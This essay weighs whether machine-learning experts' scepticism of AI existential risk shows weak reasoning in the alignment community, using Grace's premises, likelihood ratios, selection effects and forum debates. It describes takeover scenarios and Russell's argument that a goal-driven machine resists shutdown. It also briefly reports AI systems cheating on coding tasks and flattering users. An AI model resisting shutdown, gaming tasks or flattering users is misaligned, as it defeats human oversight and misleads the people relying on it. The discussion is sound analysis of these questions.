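# Expert scepticism of AI risk as evidence about the alignment community's reasoning

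## The disagreement and what people infer from it

Since about 2000, a research community has formed around the idea that artificial intelligence could become capable enough to cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from people. This is the AI risk argument, which has more than one version. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more efficient.

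Many machine learning experts reject the argument for AI risk or give it little weight. Some observers infer that the danger is probably not real. Others infer that the people who find the argument convincing must be reasoning badly, because the people who build the technology find it unconvincing. These are separate claims, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

### The basic argument

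In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace wrote down the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI as she had pieced it together from her reading and from "countless conversations in the AI risk community". Her outline is conditional on superhuman systems arriving. The version below includes that condition as a premise.

1. Developers build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.
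2. Any given system of this kind is likely to be goal-directed: it works to bring about some outcome.
3. The outcomes these systems want are likely to be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
4. Together the systems can gain enough power to take the future out of human hands, either quickly or by degrees.
5. So the future is likely to be very bad.

Grace lists three reasons for step 2. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable, because an owner can give the machine an objective and leave the planning to it. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. Finally, according to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, so a mildly goal-directed system would tend to become strongly goal-directed.

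Step 3 needs more than a mismatch of goals, since people's goals differ too and people mostly get along. Proponents claim that almost any goal, if pursued hard enough, gives a system a reason to acquire resources and control, which sets it against everyone else who needs them. They add that human values are "fragile", so a machine whose values were merely similar to ours would still produce a future of almost no worth. Even if humanity settled on an acceptable goal, it would still have to get a powerful system to adopt it, and Grace knew of no procedure for doing so. Step 4 has a fast route, through new technology or a cycle of self-improvement, and a slow one, in which more intelligent systems accumulate more than their share of money and influence.

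Grace wrote out the argument to look for holes in it, and she found many. "Goal-directed" covers everything from a thermostat to a machine that would seize the universe to keep a room at the right temperature, and it isn't clear that commercial pressure favours the dangerous kind. She thought the case for the fragility of value relied on the wrong kind of error. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose, but image models that learn from many examples rarely produce a face without a nose. On step 4, she pointed out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She also replaced "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument and found that it still more or less worked, although few people think corporations are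 about to end humanity.

Grace doubts much of the reasoning but does not reject the conclusion. She still judged existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Michael Nielsen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why well-informed people disagree about artificial superintelligence, he argued that whether machines slip out of control matters less than how much power they give the people who use them. His example is a doomsday cult that asks a superhuman system to design a virus. On this account, the danger would remain even if steps 2 and 3 both failed. Nielsen thinks that many people find the rogue-machine story implausible and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. If he is right, some of the scepticism on record applies only to the rogue-machine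 story.

### Who is inside and who is outside

The alignment community is the set of researchers, forums and organisations that formed around the AI risk argument. "Alignment" means making AI systems act according to human values or intentions. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, 2025), Celia Ford traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around the turn of the century. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the field's best-known thought experiment, about a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

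The community grew up outside academic machine learning, though it was never wholly outside academia. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the community's parent movements as largely the creation of academics and technology workers. These were effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with given resources, and rationalism, which tries to improve how people think. Members of the community debated on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, and on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor of AI, reported that non-academic safety researchers said they stayed out of the usual machine-learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that sort of paper, didn't want to, and were busy.

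Academics and the alignment community kept their distance from each other. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety field from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The related word "epistemics", which comes up constantly in this debate, means the habits and institutions by which a group forms, tests and corrects its beliefs. These include who reviews a claim before others rely on it, what happens to a member who turns out to be wrong, and whether the group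 listens to newcomers. On the treatment of newcomers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study for the observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

An outside expert is someone with relevant expertise, usually a machine-learning researcher, who does not belong to this community. Fifteen years ago it would have been fairly easy to say who that was, but it has since become hard. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophical worry into a technical agenda, with problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on, such as stopping a system from gaming the reward it learns from. Also in 2016, Stuart Russell, a veteran computer scientist, founded a centre at Berkeley for AI compatible with human interests.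 Later Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, publicly took up the concern. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes Bengio as an influential spokesperson on existential risk and notes that in October 2024 he was appointed to chair one of the working groups on a European Commission code of practice for AI.

Meanwhile, much of the safety research moved into the companies that build the systems, and people moved back and forth between those companies and outside organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at a US government centre for AI standards. It would be odd to deny that he both belongs to the alignment community and has expertise in machine learning.

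Outside opinion is informative only if an observer decides who is outside by training and affiliation before looking at what they think. Suppose thirty out of a hundred machine-learning researchers with no ties to LessWrong read the AI risk argument and come to accept it. If the observer then counts those thirty as members of the alignment community, the seventy remaining outside experts are all sceptics, but only because of how the observer sorted them. Judged by training and affiliation, Hinton and Bengio are outside experts who came to accept the argument, or something like it. The people Nielsen lists as dismissive also include respected figures, such as the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng.

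AI safety experts also disagree among themselves. Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 of them. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean met more opposition to such views than he had expected, and judged the field more divided than an outsider might infer.

Finally, some critics object to the field's culture and priorities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises complaints that the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism make it ideologically uniform, and that its focus on technology pushes the wider social effects of AI aside. A scholar can hold both complaints and have no settled view on whether advanced AI could cause extinction, so it would be wrong to count her as rejecting the AI risk argument.

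### Wrong, or badly reasoned?

In February 2023 a LessWrong user published a post asking *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong* about how AI will affect this century. The post was a response to a comment by another user, 1a3orn, about why many machine-learning engineers see no reason to engage with arguments for a high "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. 1a3orn wrote that, seen from a distance, the alignment field has long-running disputes over basic matters, makes few distinctive predictions and survives criticism of any of its parts, so an engineer could reasonably suspect something "epistemically off".

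The user who posted the question then split it into three parts, asking how likely AI is to have no great impact by 2100, how likely it is that the impact is massive but alignment is easy enough for standard machine-learning techniques, and how well LessWrong's own epistemic process works. Only the answer to the third depends on LessWrong, yet all three fell under the hypothesis that the site is "just wrong". The replies also mixed the two subjects, with some people arguing about AI and others defending the forum, including one who called its members unusually open to criticism.

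Suppose a reader learns that most machine-learning researchers think an AI catastrophe very unlikely. She reasons that they know the technology, so she lowers her own estimate of the danger. She has inferred from the disagreement that the alignment community's conclusion is false, without judging how anyone at LessWrong thinks.

Suppose a second reader learns the same fact but concludes that the forum that produced the argument must have poor standards, because a careful argument would have persuaded more of the people best placed to follow it. He is inferring weak reasoning from disagreement, and his conclusion could be right even if AI does turn out to be catastrophic.

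A sound process can reach a false conclusion. Nielsen gives the example of Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, two leading scientists who disagreed early in the twentieth century about whether carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. They trusted different simplified models, and satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Arrhenius was right about the warming, but that doesn't mean Ångström was a careless physicist. A poor process can also reach a true conclusion. Someone who fears AI because of a film about killer robots believes much the same thing as Bengio, and if Bengio is right, that person is too, even though the film was no evidence.

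If the reasoning behind a conclusion turns out to be worthless, people should give up whatever confidence they based on it. But their estimate should only return to where it was before they heard the argument, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. Someone who thought the risk from AI was 2 per cent, moved to 20 per cent after reading the argument for it, and then found that the argument was worthless should return to 2 per cent.

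### Treating disagreement as evidence

The usual tool for working out how much either reader should update is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The reader multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start by thinking it equally likely that the alignment community reasons well or badly. If widespread outside scepticism had a 90 per cent chance of arising given bad reasoning and only a 10 per cent chance given good reasoning, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and the scepticism would raise the probability of bad reasoning from 50 to 90 per cent. But perhaps outsiders would be sceptical of any argument this strange, however well made. If the chance of scepticism given good reasoning were 60 per cent, the ratio would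 be 1.5 and the probability would rise only to 60 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely scepticism would be under good reasoning as well as under bad. The hypothesis that the community's conclusion is false needs a separate ratio, which may be quite different.

The size of the ratio depends partly on whether the people who disagree are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. Two radiologists who read the same scan differently are peers, and each has some reason to doubt herself. It is much less clear who is whose peer on AI risk. A machine-learning researcher may know far more about how training works but may never have engaged with the argument, which in this debate means reading and understanding its strongest form, not just hearing its conclusion. Someone who has spent years on the argument may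 never have trained a large model. Nielsen describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously, in which neither could prove his view and each seemed to draw on a different kind of background. That looks like a disagreement between peers, yet it is hard to say what either man should do about it.

The other complication is selection effects, which are distortions that arise when something other than truth filters the people or arguments one sees. People who find the AI risk argument gripping join the forums and write more about it, while those who find it silly leave and seldom write a rebuttal. Membership rules can strengthen this effect. According to Transformer, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Selection also affects the researchers who build AI. Someone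 who comes to believe that advanced AI could kill everyone may well stop building it, and the researchers who stay will then be more sceptical on average than the original group. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than a head count suggests.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to conclude. Some think outside scepticism exposes weak reasoning, because a community that reasoned well would by now have persuaded more of the people who understand the technology, or learned from them why it could not. Others think the scepticism shows little, since many sceptics have not engaged with the argument and would have dismissed it whatever its quality. A third group recommends epistemic modesty, which means moving one's belief towards the spread of informed opinion even when one's own reading of the arguments differs. They think members of the community should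 be less confident of catastrophe but need not concede that they reasoned badly.

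## The case that outside scepticism exposes weak reasoning

If outsiders would dismiss any argument as strange as the case for AI risk, their scepticism is poor evidence about how well the alignment community reasons. People who conclude from it that the community reasons poorly therefore need to show that outsiders are reacting to real faults, and that a competent engineer can notice those faults without reading very far.

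### How the field looks to an engineer

The LessWrong debate began with a comment by 1a3orn on *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares had given up trying to persuade his colleagues. By his very rough estimate, he had spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano and another 105 with four people at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2014 he had hoped that people shut in a room together would eventually agree. He now thought that this didn't happen even over weeks, and he advised researchers to pursue whatever work they found promising.

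1a3orn thought the post also helped explain why machine-learning engineers stay away from the field. 1a3orn took three signs as "not-weak evidence" that something is wrong with how the field reasons: its long disputes over basics, its shortage of distinctive predictions and its survival regardless of criticism. But 1a3orn allowed that this evidence might be misleading.

Each sign gives an engineer a practical reason not to engage. If she finds a serious error in one camp's case, another camp probably agreed with her already, so she has refuted something that much of the field never believed. She would normally test a theory about training by training a model, but where the theory and her colleagues' ordinary expectations predict the same result, her experiments can't favour either. Ignoring the theory won't make her models any worse. And if the field doesn't change in response to sound criticism,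 she has little reason to write any.

Some insiders have made similar criticisms. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo sorted through the reasons people gave for working on AI safety and thought the community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing". He wanted research agendas to state which problem they addressed and which assumptions their success depended on.

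The obvious reply is that young sciences dispute basics too. People in alignment often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it hasn't yet settled what good work looks like. Someone replying in the same thread accepted the label, but placed alignment much closer to chemistry before the atomic theory than to mathematics. On this view, the field will probably end up discarding more than 80 per cent of what it now produces, which makes its current work unappealing for an engineer to read.

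A new field would have these disputes whether its members reasoned well or badly, so the disputes alone are little evidence either way. But the engineer's decision not to read the literature seems as sensible as before.

The subject of the disputes also matters. Soares and Christiano disagree deeply, yet both have spent years working on the same danger. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating disagreement over which risk scenarios are plausible as evidence against the whole case for working on AI. That is fair when the camps merely favour different scenarios, but less reassuring when they reject each other's reasons. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, does not find it plausible that training produces a system bent on maximising its reward, and others have built much of their case on ideas of that kind.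 If each camp has good objections to the others' routes to catastrophe, an outsider who accepts all the objections will find none of the routes convincing.

Whether AI pessimists make distinctive predictions depends on the rival theory. People who warned about AI predicted that machines would become general and agent-like, which many others denied. But some optimists also expect powerful, general agents and think they will behave well. Compared with them, the pessimist may have no distinctive prediction to make before the catastrophe itself. Defenders answer that these optimists can't name an early result that would count against the pessimist's view either. But if the evidence so far doesn't favour either view, it can't justify much confidence in either, including the high confidence that some pessimists have.

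In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for lacking a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier AI systems. They want such tests to give some support to the theory's predictions about later systems, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They found that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research.

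The book's online appendix does list six kinds of real misbehaviour, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT becoming sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think the list is just what one would expect if AIs acquire alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are things people do, so the list fits human-like drives better. Unless one of the theories specified in advance which misbehaviour to expect, the list can't do much to decide between them. (Both sides have money at stake. Barnett and his co-authors founded an AI company, Mechanize, and MIRI depends on donors who take the danger seriously.)

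One commenter flatly denied 1a3orn's claim that the field would survive any criticism. The commenter wrote that MIRI would throw a party and close if someone refuted well enough the single claim that advanced AI won't have human-friendly values by default. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that even if the most advanced systems reliably came to share human values, several weaker ones might still kill everyone before a benevolent system could fix things. That reply illustrates 1a3orn's claim well. Still, a conclusion that rests on several arguments ought to survive the loss of one, though people should become less confident in it when that happens.

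### Which arguments people find

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested how a community of intelligent and honest people could end up with a lopsided view of the evidence.

1. Because of who joins the community and who leaves, far more effort goes into developing arguments for the risk than against it.
2. People who find the risk alarming also work harder at spreading their arguments, through essays, courses and conversations.
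3. A newcomer therefore meets many polished arguments for the risk and a few hasty ones against it.
4. She would meet the same mixture whether or not the risk was large, because the mixture reflects where the effort went.
5. So she should discount the impression that the arguments favour danger.

A commenter under Soares' post illustrated the same worry with invented numbers. In the example, the world contains 50 units of evidence for doom and 500 against, and LessWrong has found 25 of the units for and 5 of those against. The total evidence is ten to one against doom, but the evidence on the forum is five to one in favour. Nobody has lied or made a mistake in logic, but members have found half of the evidence for doom and only a hundredth of the evidence against it. A reader who knew those two fractions could correct for them exactly, but in practice she has no way of knowing them.

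Suppose there were a forum devoted to the dangers of time travel. Its members list ways a careless traveller might erase humanity, split into schools over whether paradoxes are survivable, and coin terms for the different kinds. Physicists rarely visit. When one does and says that nobody is going to build a time machine, the regulars reply that she hasn't read the literature on paradoxes. A visitor who counted the forum's arguments would find hundreds for taking the danger seriously and perhaps three against, but he would learn nothing about time travel from the count.

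The comparison is partly unfair, because the physicist can appeal to well-tested theory, whereas a machine-learning researcher has no comparable theory showing that advanced AI will be safe. Companies are also trying to build the AI that the alignment community worries about. The thought experiment still shows that a large and sophisticated literature can grow up around a danger whether or not the danger is real, but because of these differences it doesn't show that the AI risk argument is silly.

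Sempere's argument has a gap, because true claims also attract more good arguments than false ones. Someone replied to the commenter with the 50 and 500 units that it is easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat, and nobody concludes from this that geographers have a selection problem. The commenter answered that an enormous amount of observation supports the shape of the Earth, and nothing close to that supports AI catastrophe. I think both are right, so counting arguments can't settle the question, and one has to find out whether anybody looked hard for arguments on the other side.

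The economist Robin Hanson has described a pattern in which small groups with counterintuitive beliefs tend to develop a private vocabulary that sceptical outsiders seldom learn. The outsiders then object that the belief is broadly implausible, rather than addressing the group's specific arguments, and insiders can easily dismiss those objections as uninformed. The specific arguments may then go for years without a close reading by a hostile expert, so errors that such a reader would quickly catch can persist.

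Quantum physicists have a private vocabulary too, but outsiders can see that transistors work, which gives them a reason to trust the vocabulary or learn it. A group whose central claim is about a future catastrophe can't offer that kind of reassurance. But Hanson's pattern would look much the same around a group that was right, so it explains how bad arguments could survive without showing that any particular argument is bad.

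### Long chains and loose concepts

Sempere also worried that many of the arguments run through a long series of steps and use imprecise concepts. Length is a problem even when the concepts are clear. Grace's outline, for example, has four premises. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it is 13 per cent.

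Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps doesn't catch errors caused by imprecise concepts. Grace points out that commercial pressure, training and coherence arguments may each favour something called "goal-directedness" without favouring the same thing. Companies might want systems that can carry out a project, while the catastrophe requires systems that pursue an outcome regardless of the consequences. A reader could then assign a high probability to the most natural reading of every step, and the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

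*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post by Logan Zoellner, takes the complaint about length further. Zoellner calls an argument bad if it is a long list of claims with little evidence for most of them, and his main example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. The weak arguments are short, and amount to the thought that AI will be powerful and powerful things can be unpredictable. He starts from outside opinion, taking 13 per cent from the prediction-market site Manifold, and ignores the bad arguments entirely. He then counts all the weak ones together as a single bit of evidence, enough to double the odds, and reports that this brings him to 30 per cent. (Doubling odds of 13 to 87 in fact gives about 23 per cent.)

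His readers objected that an argument's length depends largely on its audience. A newcomer needs the background spelled out, and many sentences only clarify which claim the speaker is making, so the argument can survive if one of them is false. Another reader replied, correctly it seems, that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make it more likely to be true. Only the steps the conclusion requires matter, so a critic who counts every sentence or list item will overstate the problem.

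Another objection was that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete as the arguments for doom. One commenter who took this view started from a probability of about one half, for lack of evidence either way. But the same rule would assign one half to many other imagined catastrophes that people know equally little about. Zoellner avoids this problem by taking the starting probability from outside opinion, which makes it only as reliable as that opinion.

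### Many arguments for one conclusion

Barnett and colleagues open their essay by complaining that there is no standard argument for them to answer. Barnett and Erdil have also found it suspicious that people in AI safety offer widely different arguments for the same conclusion. Erdil contrasts them with economists, who give much the same few reasons why tariffs are generally bad, such as comparative advantage and the gains from trade. An observer may suspect that people who give such different reasons for the same conclusion started with the conclusion.

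*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives distinct arguments for the same conclusion. One concerns competent agents whose goals differ from ours. Another is that humans dominate other animals because we think and coordinate better, so a new "species" that surpassed us at both would dominate us.

Tariffs are a convenient example for Erdil because economists have plenty of data on them. Where data are scarce, we should expect people to approach a question from several directions, and several independent routes to a conclusion can make it more probable. If there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 20 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 49 per cent.

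The problem is the assumption that the routes are independent. Suppose all three require that developers fail to give AI systems acceptable goals, that this failure has a 25 per cent chance of happening, and that each route has an 80 per cent chance if it does. Each route alone still has a 20 per cent chance, but the chance of at least one is now just under 25 per cent, about half the earlier figure. Someone who adds up arguments without looking for the premise they share will be far too confident. This is a better criticism than the suspicion about motives, because anyone can check it by writing the premises down.

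The lack of a standard text also makes it hard for the two sides to agree on what would count as a refutation. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader who was fairly convinced of the danger thought the version of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not particularly strong. He wanted the critics to draw on several texts and answer the best version. In his view, that version only needed AI preferences to differ from humanity's, not to be alien. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject this improved argument, and that a critic may reasonably assume a new book contains its authors' most careful statement. Both positions are reasonable, but a critic who answers only the book has not answered the rest of the field.

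### Evidence and publication

The academic philosopher David Thorstad objects that the community rests very large claims on abstract argument with little evidence, and that it publishes much of this work on its own forums and in its own reports instead of submitting it to journals. Outside review matters because of the problem Sempere describes. Journal referees did not choose the subject because it frightened them, so they are more likely to raise objections that forum regulars have stopped looking for.

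Peer reviewers let through plenty of poor work, and one who has never thought about advanced AI may have little to add to what a hundred forum readers would say within a day. But the forum readers chose to be there, and adding more of them won't correct for that self-selection.

The disagreement about evidence is partly about method. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggested that cautious thinkers like Thorstad doubt that certain kinds of abstract argument carry any information, rather than being afraid of extreme predictions. The commenter considered Ngo much less cautious than most people, Thorstad more cautious than Ngo, and a laboratory scientist with little patience for philosophy more cautious than either.

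Defenders reply that people must reason about some dangers before anyone can observe them. One commenter on the Mechanize essay argued that if he can work out on paper how a system might deceive its trainers, he has reason to worry about future systems even if current ones can't do it. A commenter under Soares' post similarly argued that preventing extinction can't be an experimental science. Physics is good enough to predict an asteroid impact, but predicting an AI catastrophe requires extrapolating from experiments on today's systems to much more powerful ones, and that extrapolation is uncertain. This is a good defence of reasoning without direct evidence, but it doesn't justify reaching near-certainty that way.

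### What would stand without the outsiders

Most of these criticisms would still hold if every machine-learning researcher accepted the AI risk argument. Soares and Christiano would still have failed to agree, "goal-directedness" would still be vague, the various routes to catastrophe would still share premises, the forums would still publish without referees, and distinctive predictions would still be scarce. Readers can check all of this in the alignment community's own work, and members of the community have checked some of it themselves.

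Hanson's pattern depends on sceptical outsiders because it describes how they and the insiders talk past each other. Zoellner's calculation also depends on them because it starts from their opinion. Sempere's argument depends on them only partly. The imbalance of effort could exist without any sceptics, but people who came to the subject by another path and reached a different view are a sign that the forum may have missed something.

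This creates a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an engineer dismisses the argument only because of the three signs that 1a3orn listed. An observer who has already seen the signs and lowered her opinion of the community's reasoning learns nothing more from the dismissal. She could have predicted it from the signs alone, whether the reasoning was good or bad, so for her its likelihood ratio is 1. For someone who hasn't looked at the field, the same dismissal is useful as a second-hand report of the signs. An engineer who has read the argument closely and found a particular mistake gives both of them new evidence.

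## The case that outside scepticism shows little

An engineer's scepticism is informative when they have read the AI risk argument closely and found a mistake in it. People who think outside scepticism is weak evidence doubt that many sceptics have done this. They believe that a good deal of the scepticism responds to an argument nobody made, and that much of the rest comes from people whose training doesn't equip them to judge the question, or who would have doubted any argument of this kind.

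### "Just unplug it" and "why would it be evil?"

*Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), which Stuart Russell based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, lists objections he had met in articles and at conferences. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another was that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will. He thought the most common reply among AI researchers was that we can always switch the machine off.

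His answer doesn't require a machine that wants to live:

1. Someone gives a very capable machine an objective, such as curing a disease.
2. The machine can't achieve the objective if somebody switches it off.
3. A machine that plans well enough will notice this.
4. So it will take steps in advance to stop people from switching it off.

Russell compares the objection to telling someone to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

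Much the same reasoning applies to the question of why a machine would be evil. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, said that machines won't have destructive emotions unless people build them in. Russell replied that malice and ambition are irrelevant, because a machine would protect itself and gather resources as a means to whatever objective it had. When a sceptic suggested that AI pessimists were confusing machines with people, a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied that safety researchers constantly warn against that confusion in their writing, and that many experts worry precisely because a machine's mind might be nothing like ours.

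Other objections concern timing. Andrew Ng likened the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start depends on both how distant the danger is and how long a solution takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts and treated any date more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, replied that by this reasoning Russell and Bostrom would both count as not believing that superintelligent AI was a threat.

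These are good replies, but the ones about off-switches and evil machines assume that the machines pursue a fixed objective specified by people. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes Russell's prediction that machines "designed according to the standard model", his term for such machines, will resist being switched off. An engineer who thinks future systems won't work like that is rejecting the second step of Grace's outline, the one about goal-directedness, rather than missing the point. "Just unplug it" may be her careless way of saying so. When LeCun made his remark, he may have overlooked that self-preservation follows from having goals, or he may have doubted that trained systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly.

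The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a harder objection. He thought a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals humans gave it without understanding the trouble it was causing them. Russell replied that the program might understand the trouble and be indifferent to it, because the trouble concerns things people left out of its objective. He is right about a machine with a written-down objective, but his reply is less clearly right about a system that gets both its goals and its understanding of people from the same training.

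Russell's list also can't show how common the bad objections are, since he picked them for being bad. Surveys of what sceptics have read are better evidence on that, and a later section covers them. Russell ends by complaining that sceptics haven't explained why superintelligent systems will "necessarily" remain under human control, but a person who thinks the risk is small only has to show that control is very likely.

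### Who counts as an expert

Even sceptics who understand the argument might be the wrong people to ask. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting. Russell gave a historical example in *Scientific American*. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can misjudge what his own field will lead to, but not how often that happens, because few people retell the cases in which the dismissive expert was right.

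Philosophers have a general version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when she can't judge the subject herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what third parties think of their expertise, including the credentials they have awarded;
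4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their past record of being right.

Goldman thought a novice could sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and could take this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Russell does well by this standard in his own article, but he chose which objections to answer, and the people he answers had no chance to reply in it.

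The number of experts on each side matters less than it seems, because their opinions may not be independent. Write X(H) for "expert X believes hypothesis H". Learning that X believes H multiplies the novice's odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H).

If she then learns that a second expert, Y, agrees, she multiplies again by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the view of any one of ten researchers would double the odds of H. If they all reached their views independently, their combined agreement multiplies the odds by 1,024. If nine of them simply adopted the tenth's view, it only doubles the odds.

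There is some reason to think this happened in machine learning. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay in *New Scientist*, Krueger recalled that before 2012 he knew the arguments about power-seeking machines but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. If many of his colleagues made the same assumption about each other, thousands of researchers could have agreed even though very few had examined the question. But when someone joins a forum and takes her view of AI from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, her agreement is equally weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

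Credentials don't settle the matter either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour (*Can Humanity Survive AI*), but disagree about the danger. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Hinton and more than 350 others had signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

People who say that machine-learning skill is irrelevant to forecasting should be careful how they use that list of names. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". That fairly answers the claim that no serious scientist worries about AI. But if building AI systems gives LeCun no special insight into their long-run effects, it gives Hinton none either. Their expertise would be equal even if, as a defender could reply, Hinton is warning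 about a technology he helped to create and so has less motive to exaggerate the danger than LeCun has to play it down.

Machine-learning skill matters more for some steps of the argument than for others. Whether training tends to produce systems with goals, and whether those goals would resemble ours, are largely questions about machine learning. How a system with bad goals could gain control of the future is also a question about economics, politics and security. An engineer who doubts that training will produce a single-minded agent is speaking about her own subject, but she is outside it when she adds that governments would notice the problem in time.

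Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field tries to settle a question in another. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that it is just as unreliable for novices to apply Goldman's tests for deciding which experts to trust to a live dispute. Polished debaters seem more convincing than real experts, he says, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell whether its members defer to one another too much. In long-running disputes, both sides have well-credentialed members and accuse each other of having bad incentives. He thinks people mostly use the tests to extend their existing trust to new sources.

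If Levy is right, a defender of the alignment community can't use Goldman's tests to show that the sceptics deserve little trust. But Levy would usually advise trusting experts in the relevant field over trespassers, and no established field studies the long-run effects of superhuman machines, so machine-learning researchers and forum writers are both trespassing on part of the question.

### How well experts have predicted AI

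Goldman thought that experts' past records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't tell today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see who was right.

AI researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins with psychological research on when expert judgment is reliable. Experts do well when tasks are repetitive, when they can break a problem into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. They do badly when events are unique and they get no feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has nearly all the features of the tasks experts do badly.

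Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and the same as earlier predictions that had failed.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column sorting people into experts and non-experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, where one of the entries was "expert authority". Several people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there had been an error.

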